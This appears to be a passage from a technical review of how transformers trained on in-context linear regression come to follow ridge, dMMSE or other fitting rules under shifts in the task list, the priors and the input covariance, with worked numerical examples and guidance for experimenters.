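This method also makes the direction of the error predictable. On zero-centred tasks, the network's predictions should be off by λ/(n + λ) times μ·x_q on average. A general failure on unfamiliar data would not produce this pattern. A mismatch in the tasks' covariance works the same way, but its effect depends more on the choice of test tasks. In both cases, a well-trained network minimizes its training loss, and its inner objective differs only from the test loss.

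### Finite lists and dMMSE

Training on a finite list of tasks can also make the inner objective diverge from the training loss. Raventós and colleagues drew M tasks from a standard Gaussian before training. For each sequence, they chose one of these tasks at random and generated new inputs and noise. For the 8-dimensional problems described earlier, they trained their main network, which had 8 layers, a width of 128 and 2 attention heads, for 500,000 steps on batches of 256 sequences.

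The prior is now a set of M points, and the posterior mean is a weighted average of them:

v_dMMSE = Σ_m p_m w^(m), with p_m proportional to exp(−Σ_i (y_i − w^(m)·x_i)²/2σ²),

where w^(m) is the m-th task on the list and the weights p_m sum to one. This is the dMMSE predictor (for "discrete minimum mean squared error"). It scores every listed task by its squared error on the context and gives most of the weight to those that fit well. As the noise goes to zero, it selects the single task with the lowest squared error, so the inner objective becomes least squares restricted to the list.

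dMMSE does better than ridge when the true task is on the list, but it can do much worse when the true task is missing. In the three-example context, the true task is (1.5, −0.5) and σ² = 1. Suppose the list contains the true task and (0, 0). Their squared errors are 3.5 and 9, so the true task gets a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−2.75)) = 0.94. For the query (1, −1), whose label before noise is 2, dMMSE predicts 1.88 and ridge predicts 1.5. If the list instead contains (0, 0) and (1, 1), both tasks have a squared error of 9, so dMMSE averages them to (0.5, 0.5) and predicts 0, while ridge still predicts 1.5.

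With up to about 2^6 training tasks, the network behaved like dMMSE. Its error was close to the lowest possible on the training tasks but much higher than ridge's on new tasks from the full Gaussian. Such a network's behavior matches its outer objective but not the test loss, as in the shifted-prior experiment.

### Longer lists and the threshold

With more than about 2^6 tasks, the network's predictions moved away from dMMSE and towards ridge, on both training tasks and new ones. Raventós and colleagues then increased the amount of training data while keeping the list of tasks fixed. More sequences per task should make the list easier to learn, and this held for lists of 2^10 to 2^14 tasks, where larger batches made the network less like ridge. Above a threshold between 2^14 and 2^15 tasks, larger batches made it more like ridge. Doubling the number of training steps gave the same threshold,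 and runs with the same total number of sequences gave similar results at batch sizes of 128, 256 and 512.

Above the threshold, the network follows ridge even though doing so does not fully minimize its training loss. dMMSE would do substantially better on the training tasks. Picking one task out of 2^15 takes 15 bits of information, and at this noise level the examples available for the last prediction carry about 21 bits about w, so dMMSE could usually identify the right task by the end of the sequence. Ridge does not use the list of training tasks, so it keeps its ordinary estimation error.

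The inner objective here has therefore diverged from the outer objective on the training distribution, without anyone freezing a parameter or changing the targets. The divergence improves predictions on new tasks, because ridge is the best predictor for them and dMMSE for a list of this length is clearly worse. The later assessment of model organisms covers whether a helpful divergence counts as misalignment.

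A simpler explanation would be that the network stores the list imprecisely. To test this, the researchers replaced each listed task in the prior with a small Gaussian cloud of variance ε². The best predictor for this prior is a weighted average of M shifted ridge solutions, each centred on one listed task, with penalty σ²/ε². They chose the ε that worked best on new tasks, but the network still did better than this predictor with 2^13 or more tasks. They also tested the network on tasks halfway between pairs of listed ones. It did as badly as dMMSE with 2^5 listed tasks, fell between dMMSE and ridge with 2^10, and matched ridge with 2^15.

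The result also held when each task coordinate came from a Laplace distribution instead of a Gaussian. The threshold again lay between 2^14 and 2^15, and above it the network approached the accuracy of a network trained on unlimited Laplace tasks. So the network seems to learn the best rule for the distribution from which the listed tasks were drawn, whether or not that rule is ridge regression.

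Several settings move the threshold:

- *Dimension.* It rose from roughly 2^14 to 2^15 and 2^16 as the dimension went from 8 to 16 and 32, with the signal-to-noise ratio held fixed.
- *Weight decay.* Raising it over three orders of magnitude lowered the threshold steadily, but the networks above the threshold then matched ridge less closely.
- *Model size.* A small network with 4 layers and a width of 64 had a threshold of about 2^11.5. Making it deeper or wider raised the threshold, but widening the main network had no effect.

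The main network's layers have about eight times as many weights as the small network's, and its threshold is also about eight times as high, which suggests a capacity limit. The main network probably has enough weights to store the tasks, since a list of 2^15 tasks in 8 dimensions contains about 262,000 numbers and the network's layers have about 1.6 million weights. Comparing the context with every task on the list may be harder than storing them.

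### Networks that reach ridge and then leave it

Below the threshold, the result depends on when training stops. Raventós and colleagues tracked the small network's distance from ridge on new tasks. With fewer training tasks, the distance fell to a minimum and then rose as the network moved towards dMMSE. Up to about 2^10 tasks, the training step at which the minimum occurred grew roughly as M^0.47, where M is the number of tasks. With more tasks, the distance was still falling when training ended, even after 2 million steps with batches of 512. At 2^12 tasks, the network had by then seen 250,000 sequences per task.

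Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, call this pattern transient ridge. They trained two-layer transformers on problems with 8 dimensions, 16 examples and noise of variance 0.125, using lists of 1 to 2^15 training tasks. Every longer list contained the shorter ones, so they could compare all the networks on a task that each had seen. With 16 to 128 tasks, the loss on new tasks first fell towards that of ridge and then rose to that of dMMSE. With 362 or more, the networks came to behave like ridge and continued to do so, and with 182 or 256 they ended between the two.

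These networks needed far fewer tasks than those of Raventós and colleagues, where the thresholds were about 2,900 and 23,000 tasks. The threshold evidently depends on the architecture, the noise and the length of training, so an experimenter can't copy it from another study.

Carroll and colleagues explain the pattern as a changing trade-off between loss and complexity. In Bayesian inference over a network's weights, the theory they use scores each candidate solution after S training samples by approximately

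S × loss + C × log S,

where C measures the solution's complexity and lower scores are better. Suppose dMMSE has a loss 0.001 lower than ridge but a complexity 100 higher. Ridge has the better score until S reaches about 1.4 million, and dMMSE afterwards. If the difference in loss is half as large, the change comes at about 3 million. Longer lists reduce the difference in loss and make dMMSE more complex, so both effects postpone the switch.

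Their measurements partly support this account. The estimated complexity of the trained networks rose with the number of tasks in the list and passed ridge's at around the number where transience began. But it levelled off above 32 tasks, which they take as a sign that those networks only partly reached dMMSE. Gradient descent also differs from Bayesian inference, so the formula can suggest the order of events but not the training step at which they occur.

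Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned a similar idea into a quantitative model. They treat the network's prediction as a mixture of dMMSE and ridge. After N training steps on M tasks, the log-odds in favour of dMMSE are

γN^(1−α) ΔL(M) − ΔK(M)^β.

ΔL is dMMSE's advantage in training loss, and ΔK^β is the difference between the two predictors' complexities, each raised to the power β. The researchers estimated each predictor's complexity from the compressed size of the code and data needed to run it, and fitted α, β and γ to the outputs of trained networks. In regression, the fitted model explained on average 97 per cent of the variance in the networks' predictions. Networks with wider feed-forward layers memorized more, which the fitted model represents as a smaller penalty for complexity.

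### Whether ridge would last indefinitely

Wurgaft and colleagues dispute the claim that networks above the threshold only move closer to ridge. In their regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the networks approached both ridge and dMMSE, but approached dMMSE faster. The two groups used different measures. For example, if ridge and dMMSE are a distance of 1 apart, a network's distance to ridge might fall from 0.5 to 0.4 while its distance to dMMSE falls from 1.0 to 0.7. Raventós and colleagues would report that the network moved closer to ridge, but the relative measure used by Wurgaft's group, which is 0 at ridge and 1 at dMMSE, would rise from 0.25 to 0.35.

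A rising relative distance doesn't show that the network will leave ridge. Wurgaft and colleagues infer that it probably would, given enough training, but their regression runs lasted 100,000 steps. Their model predicts that the time to the switch grows faster than linearly with M, and that it could become infinite once the two predictors give nearly the same outputs. They tested this on a simpler task, estimating the proportions of coloured balls in an urn, in runs of up to 10 million steps. The last two switches came later than predicted. The exponent of 0.47 found by Raventós and colleagues does not contradict the predicted faster-than-linear growth, because it describes when the network comes closest to ridge, not when it is halfway to dMMSE.

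Sequences generated by Markov chains, in which each symbol depends on the one before, provide some evidence for a true limit. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) finds that beyond about 2^8 chains, a network memorizes only some of them. Extrapolating the trend suggests that it would memorize none beyond about 5,000. A network also need not end up with either of the two textbook rules. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), long training on a task that a network can solve from its weights or from its context led to a hybrid of the two.

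Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, offer a different reason why ridge comes first. They studied the same regression problem with kernel regression, which fits a weighted combination of fixed features and so cannot develop new internal structure. As the number of training sequences grew, the kernel first learned the mean of the listed tasks, then an approximation to ridge built from polynomials of degree three, and finally the higher-degree terms that reproduce dMMSE.

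A degree-three polynomial, like the single linear attention layer, can express one gradient step but not the full ridge solution, so the intermediate stage is only roughly ridge. On this account, generalization to new tasks is a form of underfitting, because the model has learned the list's mean and covariance but not yet its finer structure. Turnbull and Simon matched their theory to experiments with up to 50,000 sequences, but the later part of the curve, out to 10^12, is a prediction.

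They also tested the idea on transformers, where removing the higher-order statistics of the training tasks, without changing the number of tasks, substantially delayed memorization. They conclude that memorization depends on how Gaussian the list of tasks is rather than on its length. This gives experimenters a second control, since two lists of equal length can keep a network near ridge regression for different lengths of time.

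The accounts differ on whether a network trained above the threshold settles on ridge permanently or only for a very long time. Carroll and colleagues leave the question open and mention limited capacity, too little training and a loss of plasticity as possible reasons that ridge persists. To build a network with a known mismatch, ridge only has to last as long as the experiment, and the small network's longest runs, at 250,000 sequences per task, suggest that it can.

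One-layer models are of limited use here because, as Turnbull and Simon point out, linear attention cannot represent dMMSE. A linear attention layer can still overfit in another way if the prompts themselves repeat. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, Bai and Huang (2026) solve exactly how such a layer trains on a fixed set of prompts, each with its own task. The layer has D(D + 1) relevant weights for D-dimensional inputs, or 72 in eight dimensions. Their equations show that with fewer prompts than relevant weights and no weight decay, some combinations of weights stay at their starting values. Drawing new inputs and noise at every step, as Raventós and colleagues did, avoids confusing this effect with memorization of the tasks.

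### Leaving out part of the task space

A list of training tasks leaves out almost all of the task space, but the tasks on it are spread throughout that space. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, instead removed a single region. Their tasks were unit vectors in 10 dimensions, which form the surface of a sphere, and they trained only on tasks in a cap, the region within an angle φ of a fixed direction. They trained 12 networks, with φ from 15° to 180° in steps of 15°. Each network had 10 layers, a width of 128 and contexts of 50 examples. They then tested the networks on tasks in narrow bands all the way to the opposite pole.

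Without label noise, networks trained on caps smaller than about 120° did well inside the cap and worse outside it. Networks trained on caps of about 120° or larger did equally well everywhere, including on tasks opposite the centre of the cap. With noise of variance 0.25, the transition came at about 135°. Changing the depth of the network to 2 or 3 layers or reducing the dimension to 3 left the transition near 120°.

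These angles leave out little of the task space, because most of the surface of a sphere in 10 dimensions lies near its equator. A cap of 120° covers 94 per cent of the sphere, and a cap of 135° covers more than 99 per cent. Restricting the tasks to a cap also shifts the mean of the prior, but the shift shrinks as the cap widens. The mean has a length of 0.76 at 45°, 0.26 at 90° and 0.04 at 120°, so at the angles where the networks generalize, the training tasks have almost the same centre as the full sphere. Coverage and the position of the mean can't fully explain the transition, because it occurs at about the same angle in 3 dimensions, where a 120° cap covers only 75 per cent of the sphere and its mean has a length of 0.25.

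The Bayes-optimal predictor's estimate for the cap lies on the cap only if the posterior has shrunk to a single point. Otherwise, the estimate is an average of different points on a sphere, which lies inside the sphere. For example, the average of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), which has length 0.71. With no examples at all, the best estimate for a 45° cap is the cap's mean, which has length 0.76. Goddard and colleagues compare their networks with this predictor, but mistakenly argue that its estimate must always lie on the cap because the prior gives no weight to anything else.

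The correction matters for the paper's benchmark, which is the point on the cap closest to the test task. For a 120° cap and a task at the opposite pole, the closest point on the cap is at a squared distance of 1 from the task, but an average of points around the cap's edge can have a squared distance as low as 0.25. Without noise and with many examples, the posterior shrinks to nearly one point, so the benchmark is about right. With noise, the benchmark can overstate the Bayesian predictor's error and make the networks look better by comparison.

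Their main conclusion still holds. No average of points on a 120° cap can have a squared distance below 0.25 from the opposite pole, but the noiseless networks above the transition had errors close to zero there. These networks therefore do not behave like the best predictor for their training tasks. However, this difference raises their training loss much less than ignoring a list does. Without noise, 10 examples determine the task exactly in 10 dimensions, so knowledge of the cap can improve only the first few of the 50 predictions.

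Networks trained on smaller caps learned a specialized rule. Below about 90°, they beat least squares on short contexts when the tasks came from inside the cap, so they had learned something about where the tasks lie. The network trained on the 15° cap did worse than least squares on long contexts, so its rule was not Bayes-optimal either. The network trained on the 45° cap at first used only the component of each input along the centre of the cap, and learned the other directions later.

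Goddard and colleagues combined the two kinds of restriction by training 480 networks, four for each pairing of 12 cap angles with 10 numbers of training tasks from 2^2 to 2^11. They counted a normalized test loss below 0.01 as success. Networks trained on few tasks failed on new tasks everywhere. Those trained on many tasks from a small cap succeeded on new tasks inside the cap but not at the opposite pole, while those trained on many tasks from a large cap succeeded in both places. The larger the cap, the fewer tasks the networks needed to succeed at the opposite pole.

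Other ways of restricting tasks give similar results. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) draws tasks from low-dimensional subspaces and shows that, with enough diversity, the network can generalize to regions where the training distribution has zero density. Leaving a region out of training therefore doesn't reliably make the network fail there. The region has to be large, and the experimenter has to check that the network fails in it.

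### Heavier tails

A Gaussian prior makes very large weights extremely unlikely, and ridge regression pulls them in accordingly. Student's t distribution, introduced earlier as a model of noise, treats them as less surprising. If each coordinate of w has such a prior with ν degrees of freedom and scale c, the most probable v minimizes

Σ_i (y_i − v·x_i)² + σ²(ν + 1) Σ_j log(1 + v_j²/(νc²)).

With ν = 3, a prior variance of 1, σ² = 0.25 and XᵀX = nI for n = 16 examples, ridge reduces a least-squares weight of 10 by 0.15, while the Student-t penalty reduces it by only 0.006. As with heavy-tailed noise, the formula only approximates the network's target.

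Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, prove a general bound for the Bayes-optimal predictor. After T examples, its error in identifying a task w* depends on the prior mainly through

log(1/π(w*))/T,

where π(w*) is the prior density at w*. For a single weight of 10 and a prior variance of 1, the numerator is about 51 under a Gaussian and 9.7 under a Student-t distribution with ν = 3. The heavy-tailed prior should therefore need far fewer examples to recognize an unusual task. The advantage has a price, because a second bound shows that heavier tails require more training tasks for reliable generalization.

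Their regression experiments agree with both predictions. They trained transformers on contexts of 64 examples, using task priors with the same variance and ν = 3, 5, 10 or infinity (the Gaussian case), then tested them on Gaussian tasks with the centre shifted away from zero. With unlimited training tasks, the Gaussian prior was best for small shifts and heavier-tailed priors were better for large ones. With few training tasks, the heavy-tailed priors lost their advantage.

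A Gaussian prior is better than a heavy-tailed one for creating a mismatch, because it leads to larger errors on distant tasks and gives the inner objective an exact formula. A heavy-tailed prior is still useful as a control. If a network trained with it does well on the same distant tasks, the architecture can handle them, and the Gaussian network's errors are more likely to come from its penalty.

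The bound also explains why caps are a hard case for Bayesian accounts. A task outside the cap has a prior density of zero, and Azizian and Hasan show that the best predictor's error on such a task need not approach zero as the context grows. The networks above 120° avoid this error only because they are not the best predictors for their training tasks.

### Choosing the list and the training schedule

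The choice of M depends on which loss the inner objective should diverge from. For a divergence from the test loss alone, 2^6 tasks or fewer are enough in the setup of Raventós and colleagues, and the inner objective is dMMSE for a list of tasks that the experimenter has. For a divergence from the training loss, M has to be above the threshold but small enough that dMMSE still clearly outperforms ridge on the training tasks. By the estimate of 21 bits, that advantage should fade once the list grows well beyond 2^21 tasks, because many of them will then fit any context. A reasonable range is 2^15 to 2^18 tasks, and the experimenter can compute the training losses of dMMSE and ridge directly to see how much extra loss the network incurs.

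The threshold has to be found again for every new setup. The test that takes the least compute is to train two networks on each list of tasks, one on twice as many sequences as the other, and see which is closer to ridge regression on new tasks. A small network lowers the threshold and the compute needed, but it matches ridge regression less closely. Strong weight decay also makes the match worse.

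The learning-rate schedule should also stay fixed, since it can determine the outcome. Wurgaft and colleagues found that gradually lowering the learning rate moved networks further towards dMMSE. In one regression setting, this effect appeared with 500 warm-up steps but not with 5,000.

Because the inner objective changes during training, the experimenter should save checkpoints often, especially early on, and record each one's distance from both ridge and dMMSE. A single run below the threshold can then provide one checkpoint near ridge and a later one near dMMSE, with the same architecture and training tasks. A detector that uses only the training distribution would give the same result for both.

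Drawing tasks from the whole sphere and discarding those outside the cap is impractical for small angles. In 10 dimensions, only about one task in 1.4 million falls within 15° of a given direction. Goddard and colleagues instead draw each task's component along the cap's central direction from a truncated Beta distribution, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, and then choose a random perpendicular direction for the rest.

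## Choosing test tasks that expose the difference

Testing does not change a network's weights, so it can reveal that the network's inner objective, such as fitting its contexts with λ = 4, differs from another objective, but it cannot create the difference. Test problems should be ones on which the candidate objectives give clearly different answers, because on many problems their answers are nearly the same.

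In the three-example context worked earlier, least squares gives the weights (2, −1) and ridge regression with λ = 1 gives (1.125, −0.375). Both predict 3 for the query (5, 7), so a network's answer to that query can't show which method it is closer to. For the query (1, −1) they predict 3 and 1.5. The gap is the dot product of the query with the difference between the two solutions, (0.875, −0.625). For queries of a given length, it is largest when the query points along that difference. The query (1, −1) comes within 2 per cent of the largest gap for its length.

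When a context has fewer examples than dimensions, a query can be orthogonal to every input in the context. Ridge regression with any penalty λ predicts zero for this query, as does minimum-norm least squares. But if the task prior is a Gaussian centred on μ, the Bayes-optimal prediction is μ·x_q, whatever the value of λ. Such a query therefore shows where the network's prior is centred but gives no information about λ.

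### New tasks, new queries and new inputs

Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, worked out which changes a trained network tolerates in the simplest case, a single linear self-attention layer. Their training tasks are noiseless and have identity covariance, and the inputs have a fixed covariance H. Gradient flow takes this layer to the minimum of its training loss, as mentioned earlier. The layer then fits a context of M examples with the weights

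v = Γb, where b = (1/M) Σ_i y_i x_i

and Γ is the noiseless case of the matrix given earlier for Wu and colleagues' layer.

The layer computes b from the context, but Γ is part of its weights. Without noise, b equals (XᵀX/M)w. In a long context this approaches H_test w, where H_test is the covariance of the test inputs. To get back to w, a fitting rule has to multiply by the inverse of H_test. Least squares computes that inverse from the inputs in the context. A single linear layer can't do that, so it stores the inverse that was right in training. For long training contexts, Γ is close to H⁻¹, and the fitted weights are about

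v ≈ H⁻¹ H_test w.

The layer has little difficulty with new tasks as long as the inputs keep their old covariance, because the two matrices then cancel for every w, however unlikely that w was in training. If the labels are noisy or nonlinear, the layer approaches the best linear predictor. Training on finite contexts leaves some shrinkage, as calculated earlier. But if H = I, the layer shrinks every w by the same proportion, so an unusual w reveals the shrinkage no better than a typical one.

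The layer also works on new queries, because v does not depend on the query. In a long context v is close to w, so the prediction is accurate for any x_q. The exception is a query chosen to suit a short context, like the orthogonal queries above.

If the input covariance changes, however, H⁻¹ no longer cancels H_test. When every input is c times as large as in training, the fitted weights are c²w, whereas least squares would still recover w. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the layer's algorithm is not least squares, even though its predictions can look the same on the training distribution.

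### One input direction at twice the scale

In two dimensions with H = I, long training contexts give Γ = I. A context with the inputs (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) matches the training covariance exactly. For the task w = (1.5, −0.5), its labels are 1, 2, −2 and −1, and averaging y_i x_i gives b = (1.5, −0.5), the correct weights.

Doubling the first coordinate of every input changes the labels to 2.5, 3.5, −3.5 and −2.5, and the average to (6, −0.5). The first weight is now four times too large because the doubled coordinate enters b twice, once through the input and once through the label. Least squares divides that weight by the average square of the first coordinate, 4, and recovers (1.5, −0.5).

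For tasks with τ² = 1 and queries with the same doubled coordinate, the layer's expected squared error in a long context is 36, compared with 5 for a rule that always predicts zero.

The layer is nevertheless minimizing something definite. Apart from a constant, the average squared error of a candidate v on a context is

vᵀ(XᵀX/M)v − 2v·b.

The layer's solution Γb minimizes the same expression with Γ⁻¹ in place of XᵀX/M. For long training contexts, this is the squared error that candidate weights would have if the context's inputs had the training covariance. The two objectives have almost the same minimizer on training data. On the stretched inputs, the context's squared error is minimized at (1.5, −0.5) and the layer's objective at (6, −0.5). A covariance shift is therefore a good test for this layer, because both objectives give exact predictions that are far apart.

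### Deeper networks and softmax attention

Depth does not remove the problem if the training covariance never changes. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) gives the error of a linear attention model with L layers that trained on input covariance Σ and meets Σ′ at test time:

tr Ω′ [(I − Σ⁻¹Σ′)^L]ᵀ Σ′ (I − Σ⁻¹Σ′)^L,

where Ω′ is the covariance of the test tasks. In a direction where the training variance is 1 and the test variance is s, each layer multiplies the remaining error in the weight by 1 − s. With a task variance of 1, the squared errors in that direction are as follows.

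| Test variance s | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.141 | 0.079 | 0.025 |
| 1.5 | 0.375 | 0.094 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 36 | 324 | 26,244 |

Extra layers improve the fit when the variance is below 2. When it is above 2, they make the fit much worse, because each gradient step overshoots the target by more than the previous error. The entry for one layer at s = 4 is 36, as in the worked example.

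*Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* argues that normalization makes softmax attention more robust than linear attention to a shift in the mean of the inputs. A change in covariance still causes error, which a single temperature may correct only partly. In the worked example, where one input direction doubles, the paper's formula gives a best temperature of 3.8, which lowers the error from 36 to 0.55. The first weight is then nearly right, but the second is only about a quarter of its proper size. If both directions had doubled, a temperature of 4 would have removed the error completely.

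Full transformers tolerate moderate changes. Zhang's group trained GPT-2-style networks in 20 dimensions on inputs with identity covariance, then tested them on contexts in which each coordinate's variance was drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1 and multiplied by 1, 4 or 9. The networks succeeded at a multiplier of 1 and failed at 4 and 9. In *Transformers can optimally learn regression mixture models*, Pathak, Sen and colleagues (2023) trained 12-layer transformers on tasks from a short list and rescaled all inputs by factors from 0.33 to 3. The networks coped to some extent with factors of 0.33, 0.5 and 2, but not with 3.

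Both results are consistent with a limit somewhere between two and three times the training scale, although they seem to conflict at a variance of 4, which Pathak's networks partly tolerated. The largest of 20 exponential variances averages about 3.6 at a multiplier of 1, which corresponds to a little under twice the training scale. A multiplier of 4 raises that variance to about 14, which corresponds to nearly four times the training scale.

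### Training on many covariances

If the covariance varies between training contexts, no single stored inverse works for all of them. Training a single linear layer on such contexts reduces the failure but doesn't eliminate it. Zhang and colleagues prove that gradient flow again reaches a global minimum when every context has its own random diagonal covariance. With exponential variances of mean 1 and long contexts, the best stored matrix is I/3, so the layer gets the weight right only in directions with a variance of 3. On average its prediction is a third of the correct value. Its error is a third of the label variance, compared with three times the label variance for a layer trained on identity covariance alone and zero for least squares.

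According to *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, randomly rotating the input covariance from one context to the next stops the model from storing a transform that evens out the inputs. A one-layer model can then no longer reach zero loss, and deeper networks gain more. The aim is for the model to learn a generic fitting procedure that uses the context's own inputs.

However, the range of covariances has to be limited. *On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning* (2024) calls it unreasonable to expect good behaviour on every distribution, and requires robustness only when the eigenvalues of the covariance lie between two fixed bounds. For plain gradient descent with bounds of 1 and 4, the best constant step size is 0.4. Each layer then leaves at most 60 per cent of the error in any direction, and eight layers leave less than 2 per cent.

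The GPT-2 experiments support the same conclusion. Networks that Zhang's group trained on random covariances did better on high-variance inputs, though they still did worse than least squares at a multiplier of 9. *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification* drew the variances of 8 coordinates uniformly between 0 and 2 in training. This helped under four covariance shifts, including one with variances from 8 down to 1 in randomly rotated directions.

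An experimenter who wants to expose a stored prior with a covariance shift should therefore keep the training covariance fixed. The control is a network with the same architecture trained on random covariances. If the control doesn't fail under the shift, the fixed-covariance network's errors came from what it stored, not from an inability to process large inputs.

### When the test tasks have a different covariance

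Zhang's layer handles new tasks partly because its training tasks vary equally in every direction. If they vary more in some directions, the layer stores that information too. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) calculated how this affects generalization in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*. They draw k training tasks from a Gaussian with covariance C_train and build n training sequences, each using one of these tasks chosen at random. Test tasks come from a Gaussian with a different covariance, C_test. The inputs are isotropic in both training and testing, and the model is a simplified linear attention layer fitted to the n sequences.

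Their formula is exact in the limit where the dimension d grows while the context length divided by d, n/d² and k/d stay fixed. It splits the test error into two parts:

error = e_scalar + e_misalign, with e_misalign = tr(C_test K)/d.

The scalar term depends on the test tasks only through their total variance, and on C_train only through its eigenvalues. The directions that the two distributions favour therefore matter only in the alignment term. The matrix K has the same eigenvectors as C_train, but its eigenvalues are in the opposite order, so test variance adds less to the alignment term in directions where the training tasks varied a lot and more where they varied little. Letey and colleagues prove this ordering for n above d² and conjecture that it holds otherwise.

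K behaves like a blurred inverse of C_train. The blur comes from the limited number of tasks and from an effective noise level. When n is above d², this noise level is the sum of the label noise and the average task variance, all divided by the ratio of context length to dimension. Some of the blur remains even when the labels are noiseless, as does the apparent penalty of the one-layer network analysed earlier.

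In a two-dimensional example with unlimited training data, the training tasks have variances 1.9 and 0.1 in the two coordinates, and each context has 8 noiseless examples with standard Gaussian inputs. The best linear layer multiplies the two components of b by 0.80 and 0.28. If the test tasks have the same covariance as the training tasks, the expected error is 0.46. Moving all the test variance into the first coordinate lowers the error to 0.42, while moving it all into the second raises it to 1.25. Predicting zero gives an error of 2 in all three cases.

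Letey's group checked the formula with simulations at d = 120, using 57,600 training sequences, contexts of 240 examples, and label noise with variance 0.01. The eigenvalues of C_train fell in equal steps from about 2 to about 0.02. The test tasks either had covariance C_train or varied along just one of its directions. The simulated errors agreed with the theory.

In the same simulations, greater task diversity sometimes increased the error. When the test covariance equalled C_train, the error fell steadily as the number of training tasks increased. For test tasks in poorly aligned directions, the error could fall and then rise, or rise throughout. A plausible reason is that with more tasks, the layer learns more accurately which directions rarely matter and shrinks them more. This suggests using many training tasks and testing in the weakest training directions.

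To see whether the result extends beyond linear attention, the researchers trained a two-layer transformer with softmax attention and feed-forward layers in 20 dimensions. They ranked test covariances by the transformer's error and by the alignment term, and the rank correlation was 0.99. However, the much simpler measure tr(C_test C_train⁻¹) reached 0.96, so most of the ordering follows from the transformer making larger errors along directions that were weak in training. Rank correlation also doesn't test whether the errors have the predicted size, so the result is good evidence about which tests will be hard but weaker evidence about which rule the transformer follows.

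### A matched distribution is not always the best one

Letey and colleagues prove that, for n above d² and with C_train and the total test variance fixed, the error is lowest when all the test variance lies along the strongest training direction, as in the two-dimensional example, rather than when the test distribution matches C_train. Test error can therefore be low even when the training and test distributions differ greatly.

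The training distribution can also be chosen to suit a given test. In a calculation with d = 100, contexts of 100 examples and 40,000 training sequences, the variance of the test tasks fell off across directions as a power law with exponent 0.9. When there were few training tasks, training on a steeper power law gave lower test error than training on the test distribution, because it concentrated the limited data on the directions that matter most. The benefit disappeared when the training power law was too steep or when there were enough training tasks.

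This complicates using a matched network as the reference for divergence. A network trained on a steeper distribution may have lower test error than one trained on the test distribution, even though its learned prior is wrong for the test tasks. The network's predictions therefore have to be compared with those of explicit candidate rules, computed on the same contexts.

### Low-rank tasks and unions of subspaces

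The sharpest version of misalignment gives the training tasks no variance at all in some directions. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, drew training tasks almost entirely from one r-dimensional subspace and test tasks from another at an angle θ to it. In long contexts, a linear attention layer projects its estimate of w onto the training subspace. The part of w outside it is lost, and the expected error is

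r sin²θ + σ².

The experiment used the noiseless case with r = 5 in 20 dimensions, where the formula predicts an error of 1.25 at 30° and 5 at 90°. A 6-layer GPT-2-style network trained on contexts of 150 examples matched the formula's predicted errors once it had enough examples.

The examples contained enough information for the network to avoid this error. With 150 noiseless examples in 20 dimensions, least squares recovers w exactly. So does the Bayes-optimal predictor for the training distribution, because Kwon's group gave the tasks a variance of 0.00001 in every direction so that they would not lie entirely within the subspace. Ignoring the 15 directions outside the subspace adds only 0.00015 to the training loss, so training did little to make the network fit them.

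When the training tasks come from a union of two orthogonal subspaces, the linear layer instead projects onto the span of both, which accounts for the generalization to zero-density regions mentioned earlier. In long contexts its error falls to the noise level at every angle between the two subspaces, and GPT-2 behaved the same way. Test tasks therefore have to lie outside the span to expose this projection. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, a later paper from the same group, shows that when the subspaces share some directions, gradient flow learns those first. An early checkpoint can therefore also fail inside the span.

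For full transformers with finite contexts, generalization evidently depends on how much the training tasks vary in each direction, as well as on their span. Even a narrow cap on a sphere spans the whole space, yet the networks that Goddard and colleagues trained on narrow caps failed outside them.

Takanami, Takahashi and Kabashima (2026), in *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks In-Context*, separate two causes of error outside the subspace. In their analysis, a linear attention layer's prediction consists of the projected estimate plus two noise terms that come from finite training data. One of these terms grows with the part of the estimate that lies outside the learned subspace. Suppose the tasks fill a fraction ρ of the D dimensions, and training uses M sequences without label noise and with enough distinct tasks to cover the subspace. For very long contexts, their formula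 for the error on tasks from the full space reduces to

(1 − ρ) + ρ(1 − ρ)/(M/D² − 1),

on a scale where predicting zero has an error of 1. The first term is what the projection discards. The second comes from layer weights that the training data left poorly determined. With ρ = 0.25 and M = 1.5D², the terms are 0.75 and 0.375. The total, 1.125, is worse than predicting zero, although the projection alone would be better. With 4D² sequences the second term falls to 0.06.

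Takanami and colleagues also trained a one-layer softmax model, and its error on tasks from the full space was likewise worse than guessing. They trained it on 1.5D² sequences, and the linear theory would predict this result at low rank with that amount of data. Training on more data would show how much of the error comes from the projection.

### High error from a broken computation

High error on unusual inputs may mean that the network is minimizing another objective well, or that its computation has stopped working. Only the first is evidence about the inner objective, and the size of the error does not distinguish them.

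Position encodings are a clear case of the second. Zhang's group found that the error of their GPT-2 networks jumped when test contexts were longer than the training contexts. They suspected the vectors that mark each token's position, because training never updates the vectors for positions it does not reach. *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification* tested this by training on at most 44 examples and evaluating on up to 100. A network with ordinary position encodings got much worse beyond 44, while a network without them stayed close to the Bayes-optimal predictor. Shifting the encodings by random amounts during training also helped. Removing the position encodings eliminates the error, so an objective over candidate weights v does not explain it.

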